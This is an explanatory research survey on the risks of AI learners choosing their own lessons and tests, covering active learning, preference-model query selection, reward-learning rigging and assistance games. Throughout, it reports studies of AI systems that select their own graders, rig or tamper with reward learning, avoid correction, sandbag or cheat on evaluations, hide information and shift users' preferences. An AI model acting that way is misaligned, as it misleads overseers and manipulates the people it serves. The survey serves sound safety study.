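# Risks of letting a learning system choose the situations it is taught and tested in

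## What it means for a learner to choose its own lessons and tests

Machine learning means building computer programs that improve at a task by adjusting to examples or feedback. In the simplest setup, people collect all the examples, write all the exercises and set the tests. Researchers also build programs that choose some of this material themselves. A program that sorts photographs can pick which ones a person should label, and a language model can write the mathematics problems it practises on. Researchers usually do this to cut costs, since human answers are expensive and practice on exercises that are far too easy or far too hard wastes computing time.

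All these arrangements repeat the same four steps. Something chooses a situation, which may be a question for a person, an exercise, a simulated world or a test item. The learner acts or answers in it. A grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the result, and an update then changes the learner so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A pupil taking a school exam controls only the answering. A learner that picks its own situations also controls the first step, and this can give it some control over the grading, because whoever picks the situation often determines who judges the result and how reliably.

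*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes a small test of whether a language model will choose who grades it. The model plays a customer-service agent and is told to end each conversation by giving the customer a link for rating the service. Another model plays the customers, some friendly and some belligerent. If the agent leaves out the link more often for belligerent customers, it is selecting its own graders, and the difference between the two omission rates measures how far it does so. This was one of eight settings in which a model could score well by unintended means. Every leading model tested did so at least some of the time in most of the eight.

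### Rewards and comparisons

Much of what follows concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard form. An agent (the learner) observes the state of its environment, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number, the reward. The rule that assigns these numbers is the reward function. Training searches for a policy, a way of picking actions, that makes the expected total reward as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less in this total. A reward *h* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*h*, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its full value.

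Writing a good reward function by hand is hard, and agents exploit the gaps. One of the survey's examples is an agent that quits a game early to avoid losing points. A common alternative is to show people two behaviours and ask which is better. A reward model, a network that learns to predict people's judgements, then supplies the scores. Most such models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

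P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of the two behaviours. The probability that a person prefers A depends only on the difference between them. It is 50 percent when the scores are equal, about 73 percent when A leads by one point and about 95 percent when A leads by three. Fitting estimates the scores from people's answers. If people prefer A in three comparisons out of four, the scores that make those answers most probable differ by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. With many pairs, training adjusts the network until its scores make all the answers together as probable as possible.

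The full procedure alternates between the two kinds of training. It sends out queries (questions to a person or judge) about the learner's recent behaviour, refits the reward model to the answers, and trains the policy on the new scores. The queries therefore depend on what the learner has recently done, even when nobody has given it a choice. The formula has no term for who picked the pair, or for anything the learner did beforehand to influence the person answering.

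### Ten questions or two thousand

Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which a selection rule, which may be a formula or a trained model, chooses the next query. A toy problem shows how many queries it can save. Suppose every case is a number between 0 and 1, and a person accepts cases at or above some cut-off and rejects the rest. The learner has to locate the cut-off to within 1/1000.

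Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, above which points are accepted. If it can choose its questions, it first asks about 0.5. An acceptance puts the cut-off in the lower half and a rejection puts it in the upper half. The learner then asks about the middle of the remaining half. Each error-free answer halves the interval, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1024. A learner that receives evenly spread random points has to wait for one to land close to the cut-off on each side. With *n* points, the nearest on either side is about 1/*n* away on average, so the gap is about 2/*n* wide, and narrowing it to 1/1000 takes about 2,000 answers. The advantage of choosing grows with the precision required. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta gives the example of a problem that needs a million random labels but only about 20 with halving.

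Savings in practice are smaller but still large. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a language model on comparisons selected partly by an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000. They projected a thousandfold saving by extrapolating to a million comparisons. A larger model stood in for the human judges throughout, and part of the gain came from updating the language model continuously rather than from choosing the comparisons.

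In some problems, a learner cannot halve the remaining possibilities with each question. If the person accepts only cases inside a band that covers 1/1000 of the full range at an unknown place, each rejection rules out little more than the neighbourhood of one point, and the learner needs on the order of a thousand questions to find the band. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) uses such intervals to show that a learner able to request a counterexample to its current guess can be exponentially more powerful than one that can only ask about particular cases.

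The same toy problem shows how one wrong answer can mislead a learner that chooses its own questions. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.3, but the person mistakenly rejects 0.5 on the first question. The learner concludes that the cut-off is higher and asks about 0.75, then 0.625, then 0.5625, and so on, all of which the person correctly accepts. After ten answers, nine of them right, the learner places the cut-off between 0.5 and 0.501. This estimate is off by 0.2, about two hundred times its apparent precision. A mistake on the tenth question would have shifted the estimate by a thousandth at most. A person who errs once in twenty answers has only about a 60 percent chance of getting all ten right. A learner given two thousand random points is much less sensitive to a single mistake. About 1,400 of the points lie above 0.3, and a learner that picks the cut-off contradicting the fewest answers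 will disregard one mistaken rejection among them.

The most informative cases for a learner to ask about are typically also the most error-prone, since both kinds lie near the decision boundary (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, *Agnostic Active Learning*, 2006). One remedy, used by the search routine in *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017), is to repeat each yes-or-no question until the average answer is clearly above or below one half. This takes few repetitions as long as answers beat chance by a fixed margin right up to the boundary. If they approach chance near it, most of the saving in questions is lost. Repetition also doesn't help when the person answering is consistently mistaken.

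Balcan and colleagues designed an algorithm that makes no assumption about where errors come from. It never discards a candidate cut-off because of one answer. In each round, it draws random cases from the range where the remaining candidates disagree, calculates upper and lower bounds on each candidate's error rate, and drops only those whose lower bound exceeds the smallest upper bound. For cut-offs, this preserves the dramatic reduction in the number of answers needed when errors are rare relative to the accuracy wanted, but when errors are common, no selection rule can reduce that number much.

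Even if every answer is correct, the ten halving questions also can't show how common acceptable cases are in real use. With the cut-off at 0.3, seven of the ten questions fall within 0.02 of it, and the person accepts five cases and rejects five. The tally would be the same whether 70 percent of real cases were acceptable or only 2 percent. Two thousand cases drawn at random from real use would give the share to within a percentage point or two.

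A learner that chooses which cases to have labeled can miss a region where it is wrong. Dasgupta describes data in four clumps along a line, holding 45, 5, 5 and 45 percent of the cases. A learner labels a few random cases, most likely from the two big clumps, and from then on always asks about the case nearest its current boundary. The boundary starts inside one small clump, so every later question falls there. The learner never examines the other small clump and gives all of it the wrong label. It ends with 5 percent error when 2.5 percent was possible, however many more labels it requests. Learners avoid this problem if they keep every candidate boundary not yet ruled out and ask about cases where those candidates disagree.

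Learning a good rule is a different task from measuring how good it is. Balcan and colleagues found that, for some families of rules, a learner can pick a rule close to the best with fewer samples than it would take to estimate that rule's error rate to the same precision. The learner may therefore finish training well before anyone can tell how accurate its rule is.

### Three degrees of choice

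Halving chooses questions by a fixed formula. People write the formula, training never changes it, and it gains nothing from one answer over another. It can still choose bad questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) considers a household robot that has to learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Splitting the range in half leads it to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can answer reliably. The paper also proves that a popular formula called volume removal reaches its maximum when the robot offers identical options, because the formula favours unpredictable answers and a choice between identical options is as unpredictable as possible. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the optimisation usually stopped short of the true maximum.

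The replacement, information gain, is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have in giving it. Two identical options score one bit minus one bit, which is zero. A pair that splits the robot's hypotheses evenly, and that any user could choose between with confidence, scores one bit. In simulations the robot learned faster this way, and users found the questions easier.

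Training rewards a trained chooser for its picks. In self-set training, for instance, one model (the proposer) writes exercises and another (the solver) attempts them. Suppose the proposer gets the most reward when the solver succeeds half the time, on the theory that such exercises are neither trivial nor hopeless. An exercise that asks the solver to guess a coin toss meets that standard perfectly and teaches nothing. A fixed formula with this flaw would keep making the same mistake, but training pushes a trained chooser toward finding such flaws, because each update strengthens whatever was rewarded.

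In the loosest degree of choice, the system has no selection rule, but its ordinary behaviour influences what it encounters next. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users, driving away the unpredictable ones or narrowing the interests of those who stay.

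They reduced this to a minimal test. A program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction is zero for each. But a prediction above 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step. This distortion adds about 0.25 to the squared error, so it lowers the total whenever the randomness it removes would have added more than that. Programs did not learn to do this under ordinary training, which corrects each prediction by its immediate error. They then added an outer loop that trained several copies side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Although the measure of success was unchanged, many programs now distorted their predictions, because the outer loop favoured copies that had made their own later predictions easier. Moving learners between environments, so that none could benefit from its own distortions,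 fixed the problem in this test but did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

### Manipulation, unsafe exploration and evaluation gaming

In this setting, a learner manipulates the people who teach or judge it when its influence on them raises its score by changing their answers instead of improving its behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues note the concern that an agent may have an incentive to push its human teacher towards feedback that is easier to satisfy. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives are the easiest to establish, and they can exist in systems as simple as the two-number predictor, to which nobody would ascribe intent. The risk arises for an agent that can choose which parent to ask, in preference training where a model's uncertainty determines the comparisons, and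 for chatbots that learn from their users' ratings. The first case is simple enough that the conditions for the risk can be stated exactly.

Unsafe exploration means entering a dangerous situation or trying a dangerous act to learn from the outcome. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the dilemma as whether an agent should visit situations that may be bad but would teach it more about the reward function. Asking people about imagined behaviour is one way to try to get that information without carrying out the act. The risk is also relevant to language models that set their own exercises, agents trained in environments chosen because the agents do badly in them, and automated red-teaming, the deliberate search for situations in which a system fails or does harm.

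Evaluation gaming is getting a test result that misrepresents what a system can do or would do in use. The result may be too low, and *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) includes deliberate underperformance to escape restrictions that a high score would trigger. That taxonomy applies the term only to strategic behaviour, but a distorted score misleads its readers whether or not the distortion was strategic.

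A test score may also be too high because the model cheated. In its hacking tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as breaking the rules or leaving the scope of the task to reach the goal by a shortcut, such as searching the internet for the solution. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model examined tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 7.8 to 14.1 percent of test runs across five models. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. It also reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published scores.

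Test-takers can influence a test without breaking any rules. In an adaptive test, each answer helps decide the next item, and some exams let test-takers choose which questions to answer. Automated red-teaming raises the related problem of how to judge a system from a sample of failures found by deliberately searching for them. When a model in training writes the exercises that measure its progress, a rising success rate may only mean that the exercises have become easier.

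## Manipulation in theory: an agent that picks which parent to ask

A child will become either a banker or a doctor, and decides by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* to work out exactly when a learner can steer what people teach it. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and only 1 if it is "doctor". If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", a reward-maximising child will ask its mother. Neither parent lies and the child pressures no one, but it still controls the answer by choosing whom to ask.

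The problem affects agents that learn a reward function while they are already acting to maximise it. Researchers usually keep the two stages apart. When both happen at once, the agent's actions can influence the answers that define its goal. The paper values a policy π as

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h)

Here *h* is a complete history of what the agent did and observed, and P(h | π) is the probability that policy π produces it. R is one of the candidate reward functions, banker or doctor. The learning rule, P(R | h), gives the probability of each candidate after *h*, and R(h) is the score of *h* under R. An agent can raise V by doing well under whichever R is likely to be correct, as its designers intend. It can also raise V by producing histories that make an easily satisfied R probable under the learning rule.

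### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable rules

To detect this kind of steering, Armstrong and colleagues calculate the reward function that the agent can expect to end up with:

E(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R

The result is a mixture of reward functions, such as half banker and half doctor. A learning rule is riggable if the choice of policy can change this mixture, either at the start or from some point partway through, and unriggable otherwise.

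The condition is modelled on a law of probability called conservation of expected evidence. Someone who gives a hidden coin a 50 percent chance of showing heads will be certain one way or the other after looking, but the average of those two possible beliefs is still 50 percent. Turning the coin over, unlike looking at it, can push the expected belief towards heads. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a summary of the paper, Armstrong points out that "start at 50–50 and update on what you last saw" describes both activities equally well.

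A rule is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on what the world is like, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but never alter it:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The symbol μ stands for a possible environment, in the example a pair of answers the two parents would give. Every uninfluenceable rule is unriggable, but some unriggable rules can still be influenced.

The child's rule of accepting the first answer can fall into any of these classes, depending on what the child believes beforehand. If the child believes the parents always agree, and are equally likely to say banker or doctor, the correct career is a fact about the family. Either parent's answer reveals it, so the rule is uninfluenceable.

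If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss between banker and doctor, each career has a probability of one half whichever parent the agent asks, so the rule is unriggable. The agent can still influence the result. In a family where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the probability of banker is 1 if the agent asks the mother and 0 if it asks the father. An uninfluenceable rule would give the same probability in that family whichever parent the agent asked.

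If the child is sure that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, asking the mother makes the expected reward function entirely banker, and asking the father makes it entirely doctor. The rule is therefore riggable, though it is not for a child with no idea of its parents' opinions. Only the child's prior knowledge differs between the two cases, so inspecting a learning rule alone cannot show whether it is safe. A child that starts with no idea could make the rule riggable by overhearing its parents' opinions before asking.

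Some rules that look careful are riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that finds out whether people want cake or death by questioning two guards, one of whom always lies. If the AI picks a guard at random and accepts the answer, it is following a proper learning process in the formal sense, even though the answer may be false. The process becomes riggable if the AI instead tries to work out which guard is truthful and accepts that guard's answer only once it is certain. If death is easier to deliver and the truthful guard is likely to say cake, the AI does better by stopping its investigation just short of certainty.

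Unriggable rules can also go badly wrong. In the paper's chess example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays and which result earns it a point. On heads, it plays white and scores if white wins. On tails, it plays black and scores if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the sides, so that it scores when its own side loses. Each reward function is 50 percent likely whether or not the agent swaps them, so the rule is unriggable. The agent will still swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

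Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable rule leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable rule, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The equivalent goal may be strange, however. In the example with two independent parents, the child acts as if the correct reward were 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward in families where both parents would say banker, and an equal mixture of the two rewards in families where the parents disagree. The child's actions cannot change this goal, but nobody intended the child to learn it.

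### The gridworld runs

In the paper's experiments, an agent starts on a grid of twelve squares, with money one step to its north and a stethoscope one step to its south. The father is one step west of the start and the mother is two steps east. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward function, and each step subtracts 0.1. If the agent takes either object without asking a parent, the learning rule gives the two reward functions equal weight.

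Armstrong and colleagues trained the agents by Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to in each state. They repeated the training 1,000 times for each set of beliefs about the parents. For comparison, they also trained an agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, whether or not it asked her. They treated her answer as the correct one.

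| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Score by the reward it learned | Score by the correct reward | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
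| Always the same answer, equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the agent knows that its parents disagree, it walks to the mother and back before taking the money, using five steps instead of one. It already knows what she will say, but the rule gives full weight to the banker reward only after she has said it. The detour lowers the agent's reward by 0.4 whichever career is correct.

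When both parents would say doctor, asking either of them would commit the agent to a goal worth at most 0.7 after subtracting the penalty for walking. If the agent avoids asking, the banker reward keeps half the weight, so getting the money is worth 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step). Under the correct reward function, the agent loses 0.1 and gains nothing.

With independent answers, the agent asks the father because he is closer. It then expects either 9.7 or 0.7, which average 5.2. If only the mother's answer counts, the four equally likely families yield 9.7, 0.7, −0.3 and −0.3, which average 2.45. The loss arises only because the experimenters meant the mother and the agent's rule treats the parents as interchangeable. If they had meant the father, the agent's behaviour would have been ideal. The agent's refusal to ask is a failure whichever parent they meant, since both parents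 would have given the same answer.

The agent could learn to do this without reasoning about its parents' minds, because training scored each run by the reward function the agent ended up with and strengthened whatever behaviour led to a high score.

### Losing under every candidate reward

A reward-maximising agent with a riggable rule may take an action that is worse under every goal it could have. Suppose asking the mother, who will say banker, now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 minus 1 is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father. Yet asking the father would have scored one point more under either reward function.

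The discussion of *Why we want unbiased learning processes* has a more troubling example, in which an agent can either give a person heroin or ask first. If it gives the heroin, it sees a look of ecstasy and adopts a reward function that assigns 5 to giving and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person says no, and it adopts one that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. Asking is better by two points under both reward functions. But the agent compares the 5 it would get after giving with the 1 it would get after asking, so it gives the heroin.

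Armstrong and colleagues prove that a rule is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions produces a loss of this kind. Relabelling keeps the learning rule the same but consistently replaces the candidate reward functions with others. Whether an agent with a riggable rule throws reward away therefore depends on the particular payoffs. An agent that acts optimally under an unriggable rule never accepts a loss that is certain under all candidates, whatever the payoffs.

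### Using the answer people would have given

The comparison agent in the gridworld illustrates the paper's remedy, which can make any learning rule uninfluenceable. The designers pick a default policy, such as walking straight to the mother, and define the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following it. In the paper's example, an agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope within the hour can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise what somebody *would* have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own note, because the note carries no information about what that person would have written.

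Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the remedy's main drawback, which is that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to get a great deal right in advance, including exact definitions of "asking" and "parent". An uninfluenceable rule can also settle on a bad goal. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, one critic imagines a rule that always settles on rewarding the human teacher's smiles. The agent cannot change that reward function, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher.

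In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use the term "feedback tampering" for an agent's influence over how people train or update its reward function. They note another weakness of the counterfactual remedy: the agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the default policy. That could include a correction prompted by the agent's own mistakes.

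They also describe a design that lets people make changes along the way. In their example, an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but a mistake in its reward function makes it collect rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by, and the agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each type of object between +1 and −1. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

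The design that works also judges plans by the current reward function, but it assumes that function will never change. Such an agent has no reason to seek out or avoid correction, and in the example it ends up gathering diamonds. However, it cannot prepare for a correction it could have predicted. By contrast, an agent uncertain about its future goals may be more careful about side effects in the meantime.

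### Which learners have the incentive

The argument applies only to an agent that maximises the reward it is still learning. A rule that picks questions only for their information does not favour any particular answer. Under the information-gain formula that Bıyık and colleagues recommend, a question whose answer is already known scores zero, so the child would not ask its mother if it already knew she would say banker. If the parents' answers are independent coin tosses, asking either one scores one bit, whether the answer turns out to be banker or doctor. The incentive to manipulate also disappears if all the questions are asked before training starts and the reward function stays fixed during training.

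Training that alternates between collecting judgements and updating the agent falls between these extremes. The risk then depends on whether an action's score includes its effects on later judgements, as the outer loop's score did in Krueger and colleagues' two-number test. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) argues on these grounds for having people judge each action separately instead of rating their overall satisfaction. An action may still shift a user's later preferences, but training does not favour the shift because it does not affect that action's score.

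Seeking only information can also cause harm. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the agent's only incentive concerning human feedback in their uninfluenceable designs is to make it more informative. They give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

### The reply from assistance games

Some researchers answer that the parent problem comes from a badly built agent. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows at first. The person's words and actions are evidence about the reward function but do not determine it. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which trains assistants on this basis, states that assistance games remove incentives for deception.

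In the child's case, suppose each career has a 50 percent chance of being right and the mother's answer is correct 80 percent of the time. After hearing "banker", the child should give banker an 80 percent chance, and after hearing "doctor", 20 percent. Each answer is equally likely in advance, so the child's expected belief in banker stays at 50 percent. If the child knows that its mother says "banker" whatever the truth is, it learns nothing by walking over to ask her, because it was already certain of her answer.

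In the discussion of Armstrong's essay *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Rohin Shah traces the fault to splitting the agent into two parts. One part estimates the reward by a fixed formula, and the other acts to maximise that estimate, using a more accurate picture of the world. The acting part can then exploit the estimator's mistakes. A single agent that reasons by probability throughout would take into account anything it knew about how an answer came about when deciding what the answer counts for. A critic in an earlier exchange, *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, could see rigging arising only if designers dictated the update directly or let the person's preferences depend on the AI's actions.

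Armstrong responds in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that evidence about preferences means nothing without an assumption linking what people do to what they want. Suppose people refuse heroin when asked beforehand but ask for more once they have had it. An assistant that assumes people know and truthfully express their goals has to find a reward function that fits both facts. One such function is "heroin is good for people who received it before anyone asked them, and bad for everyone else". The assistant can maximise that reward by forcing heroin on people without asking, and no part of the assistant has deceived another. Armstrong's example in the earlier exchange was a person who reports being happy at gunpoint. An assistant that assumes people are perfectly rational would conclude that this person enjoys being threatened.

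Shah accepted much of this and narrowed the claim. An optimal assistant will not rig its learning relative to the beliefs built into its assistance game, but it can still do harm in other ways if those beliefs are wrong. Armstrong agreed that rigging is impossible when the AI truly cannot influence the goal, but added that many procedures only appear to meet that condition. For example, a procedure that starts at 50–50 between cake and death and updates on what the programmer says can be rigged, even though it looks like ordinary learning from evidence.

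The reply therefore rules out one mechanism of manipulation and makes safety depend on the accuracy of the assistant's model of people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the assistant's update depends on the person's whole strategy as well as the observed action, because the strategy determines how likely that action was under each possible goal. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, add that the usual assumption of near-optimal human choices can fail when people are still discovering what they like. In their setting, a person who does better alone is not always easier to help, since the assistant may learn more about which options gave rewards from a less successful strategy.

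An assistant may hide information from a person even when their shared goal is modelled correctly. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study cases in which the person and the assistant each see only part of the situation. They prove that if the person acts only on immediate outcomes, the best assistant may need to hide information to find out what the person prefers. By controlling what the person sees, the assistant turns an ordinary decision into a query about those preferences. This incentive disappears if the person plays optimally or has a separate channel for stating preferences. The assistant may also hide information from someone who makes more errors when fully informed.

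### When the goal itself can change

The assistance-game reply treats the person's goal as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and lets the AI's actions change how a person evaluates things. In its example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes at first and later comes to value. If the AI maximises Bob's reward as he judges it at each moment, the first exposure gives −100 and each later one gives +100. Showing him the theories breaks even over two steps, and over three or more the best policy is to convert him. This is the parent problem again, except that the AI changes one person's answer instead of choosing which of two people to ask. Emmons and colleagues cite experiments in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

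Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a person's preferences can change only once and irreversibly. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but can create others. A recommender that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait that it would avoid if it planned further ahead, because clickbait erodes users' trust.

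Using the person's original preferences does not solve the problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will try to keep him one. The counterfactual approach, which uses the preferences people would have had without the AI, also has problems. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it, and left alone he would never pursue it. An AI guided by the preferences he would have had without it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either risks rewarding undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI can often do nothing.

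Assistance games have recently become far larger, but this difficulty remains. Earlier studies used about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* handles roughly 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person's preferences differ from round to round, but requires them all to be fixed before the game begins, so the assistant cannot influence them. For the adaptive setting, where preferences are not fixed in advance, the paper proves fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance.

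## Preference training in which the model's uncertainty picks the comparisons

Most working systems that select their own comparisons choose pairs whose winner the reward model cannot yet predict. Unlike the child in the parent problem, such a system has little incentive to steer the people who judge the pairs, but it can still waste their effort or select the pairs they judge worst.

### Three reward models that disagree

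Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without showing them the score. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and adjusted its policy to earn more of the reward predicted by a reward model. The system sent a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behaviour, and the person could prefer one, call them equal or decline to compare them. The system also refitted the reward model to all the answers collected so far.

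The system chose the pairs using an ensemble of three reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as the person would see, had each model predict the winner, and passed on the pairs whose predictions varied most. Suppose the three models give clip A a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of winning. The average is 50 percent and the variance is about 0.11. If all three give it 50 percent, the average is the same but the variance is zero. The variance therefore distinguishes pairs the models have not yet learned about from pairs that all three predict are a toss-up.

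Christiano and colleagues called this selection method a crude approximation and reported that in some tasks it "actually impairs performance". They found this through ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time. One version chose its queries at random, and another trained only one reward model, so it could not use disagreement between models to choose them. Each robot run used 700 simulated answers, and each Atari run used 5,500.

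A third version asked all its questions at the start of training, and its failures were more striking. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so volleys went on endlessly. The early clips showed an unskilled player, so the reward model captured only part of what makes for good play, and the agent maximised that part. It was essential to ask about the agent's current behaviour, but not to choose the most disputed clips.

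Selecting comparisons better could not have saved much money. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 answers for an Atari game took about five hours of human labour, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. Better selection could save more when each answer requires an expert or a lot of reading.

### Sixteen answers and a hundred estimates

The Google DeepMind method that matched 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000 applies the same idea to a language model of nine billion parameters. Asghari and colleagues process prompts in batches of 64, and each batch goes through five steps:

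1. The current language model writes sixteen answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. A reward model scores every answer a hundred times, using a hundred small networks attached to one large shared network. Each small network contains a random part that training never changes, so the hundred scores tend to differ for answers unlike those already judged.
3. For each pair, the system turns the scores into a hundred Bradley-Terry probabilities and calculates their variance. The pair with the largest variance becomes the query.
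4. The judge picks a winner in each of the 64 chosen pairs, and training adjusts the main reward estimate and all the small networks.
5. Training updates the language model, which then answers the next 64 prompts.

In one prompt, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a preference between those two would reveal almost nothing. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

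The experiment compared four methods, which helps separate the effect of updating the models from the effect of selecting the comparisons. The offline method collects every comparison on answers from the original model, then trains the reward model, then the language model. The periodic method repeats this process every 25,600 comparisons, using answers from the latest model. The online method updates both models after every batch but randomly selects which two of the sixteen answers to compare. The full method adds the uncertainty estimate and uses it to select the pair.

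All three alternatives did much better than the offline method, and the full method did best. Asghari and colleagues conclude that continuous updating and selection each bring large gains. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented this.

The thousandfold saving depends on a fitted curve. For each method, Asghari and colleagues modelled the win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the trained model's answer to the original's, as

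w(*n*) = 1 − 0.5 × (*n*/*a*)^−*b*

where *n* is the number of comparisons and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the results. Extending the curves puts the full method after a million comparisons level with the offline method after a billion. That is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment, and a small error in *b* would change the figure greatly.

A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the judge. It scored both answers, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew the winner at random with that probability. Verdicts on close pairs were therefore noisy, as they would be from people. But the noise followed exactly the formula that the learner assumes, and the simulation left out human fatigue, misreading and changes in standards. The same simulator was also used to calculate the win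 rates, so the experiment measured how quickly a model learns to satisfy this simulated judge.

### Large gaps in quality

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, reached a different conclusion about which pairs to choose. Thirty open models from twelve families answered each prompt. An ensemble estimated each answer's quality, with a margin of error, and a selection rule picked two answers. A language model then rated both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following.

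They used the resulting comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the language model directly, without a reward model, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

Two of the rules, InfoMax and DeltaUCB, can pick different pairs from the same candidates. Suppose two answers have equal estimated scores, each uncertain by one point either way. The probability that the first wins could be anywhere from 12 to 88 percent. In another pair, the first answer leads by three points and each score is uncertain by half a point either way, so its probability of winning is between 88 and 98 percent. InfoMax picks the first pair because its range is wider, while DeltaUCB picks the second because its upper limit is higher.

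The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points. The fine-tuning column shows the average across four benchmarks after DPO, and the last column shows the score of a reward model trained on the same comparisons. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points in the fine-tuning column and below 2 points in the last column as noise.

| How the rule picks two answers | Fine-tuning | Reward model |
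|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Widest range of possible outcomes (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that could each be the best (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| One plausibly best and one plausibly worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model, with no judge (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

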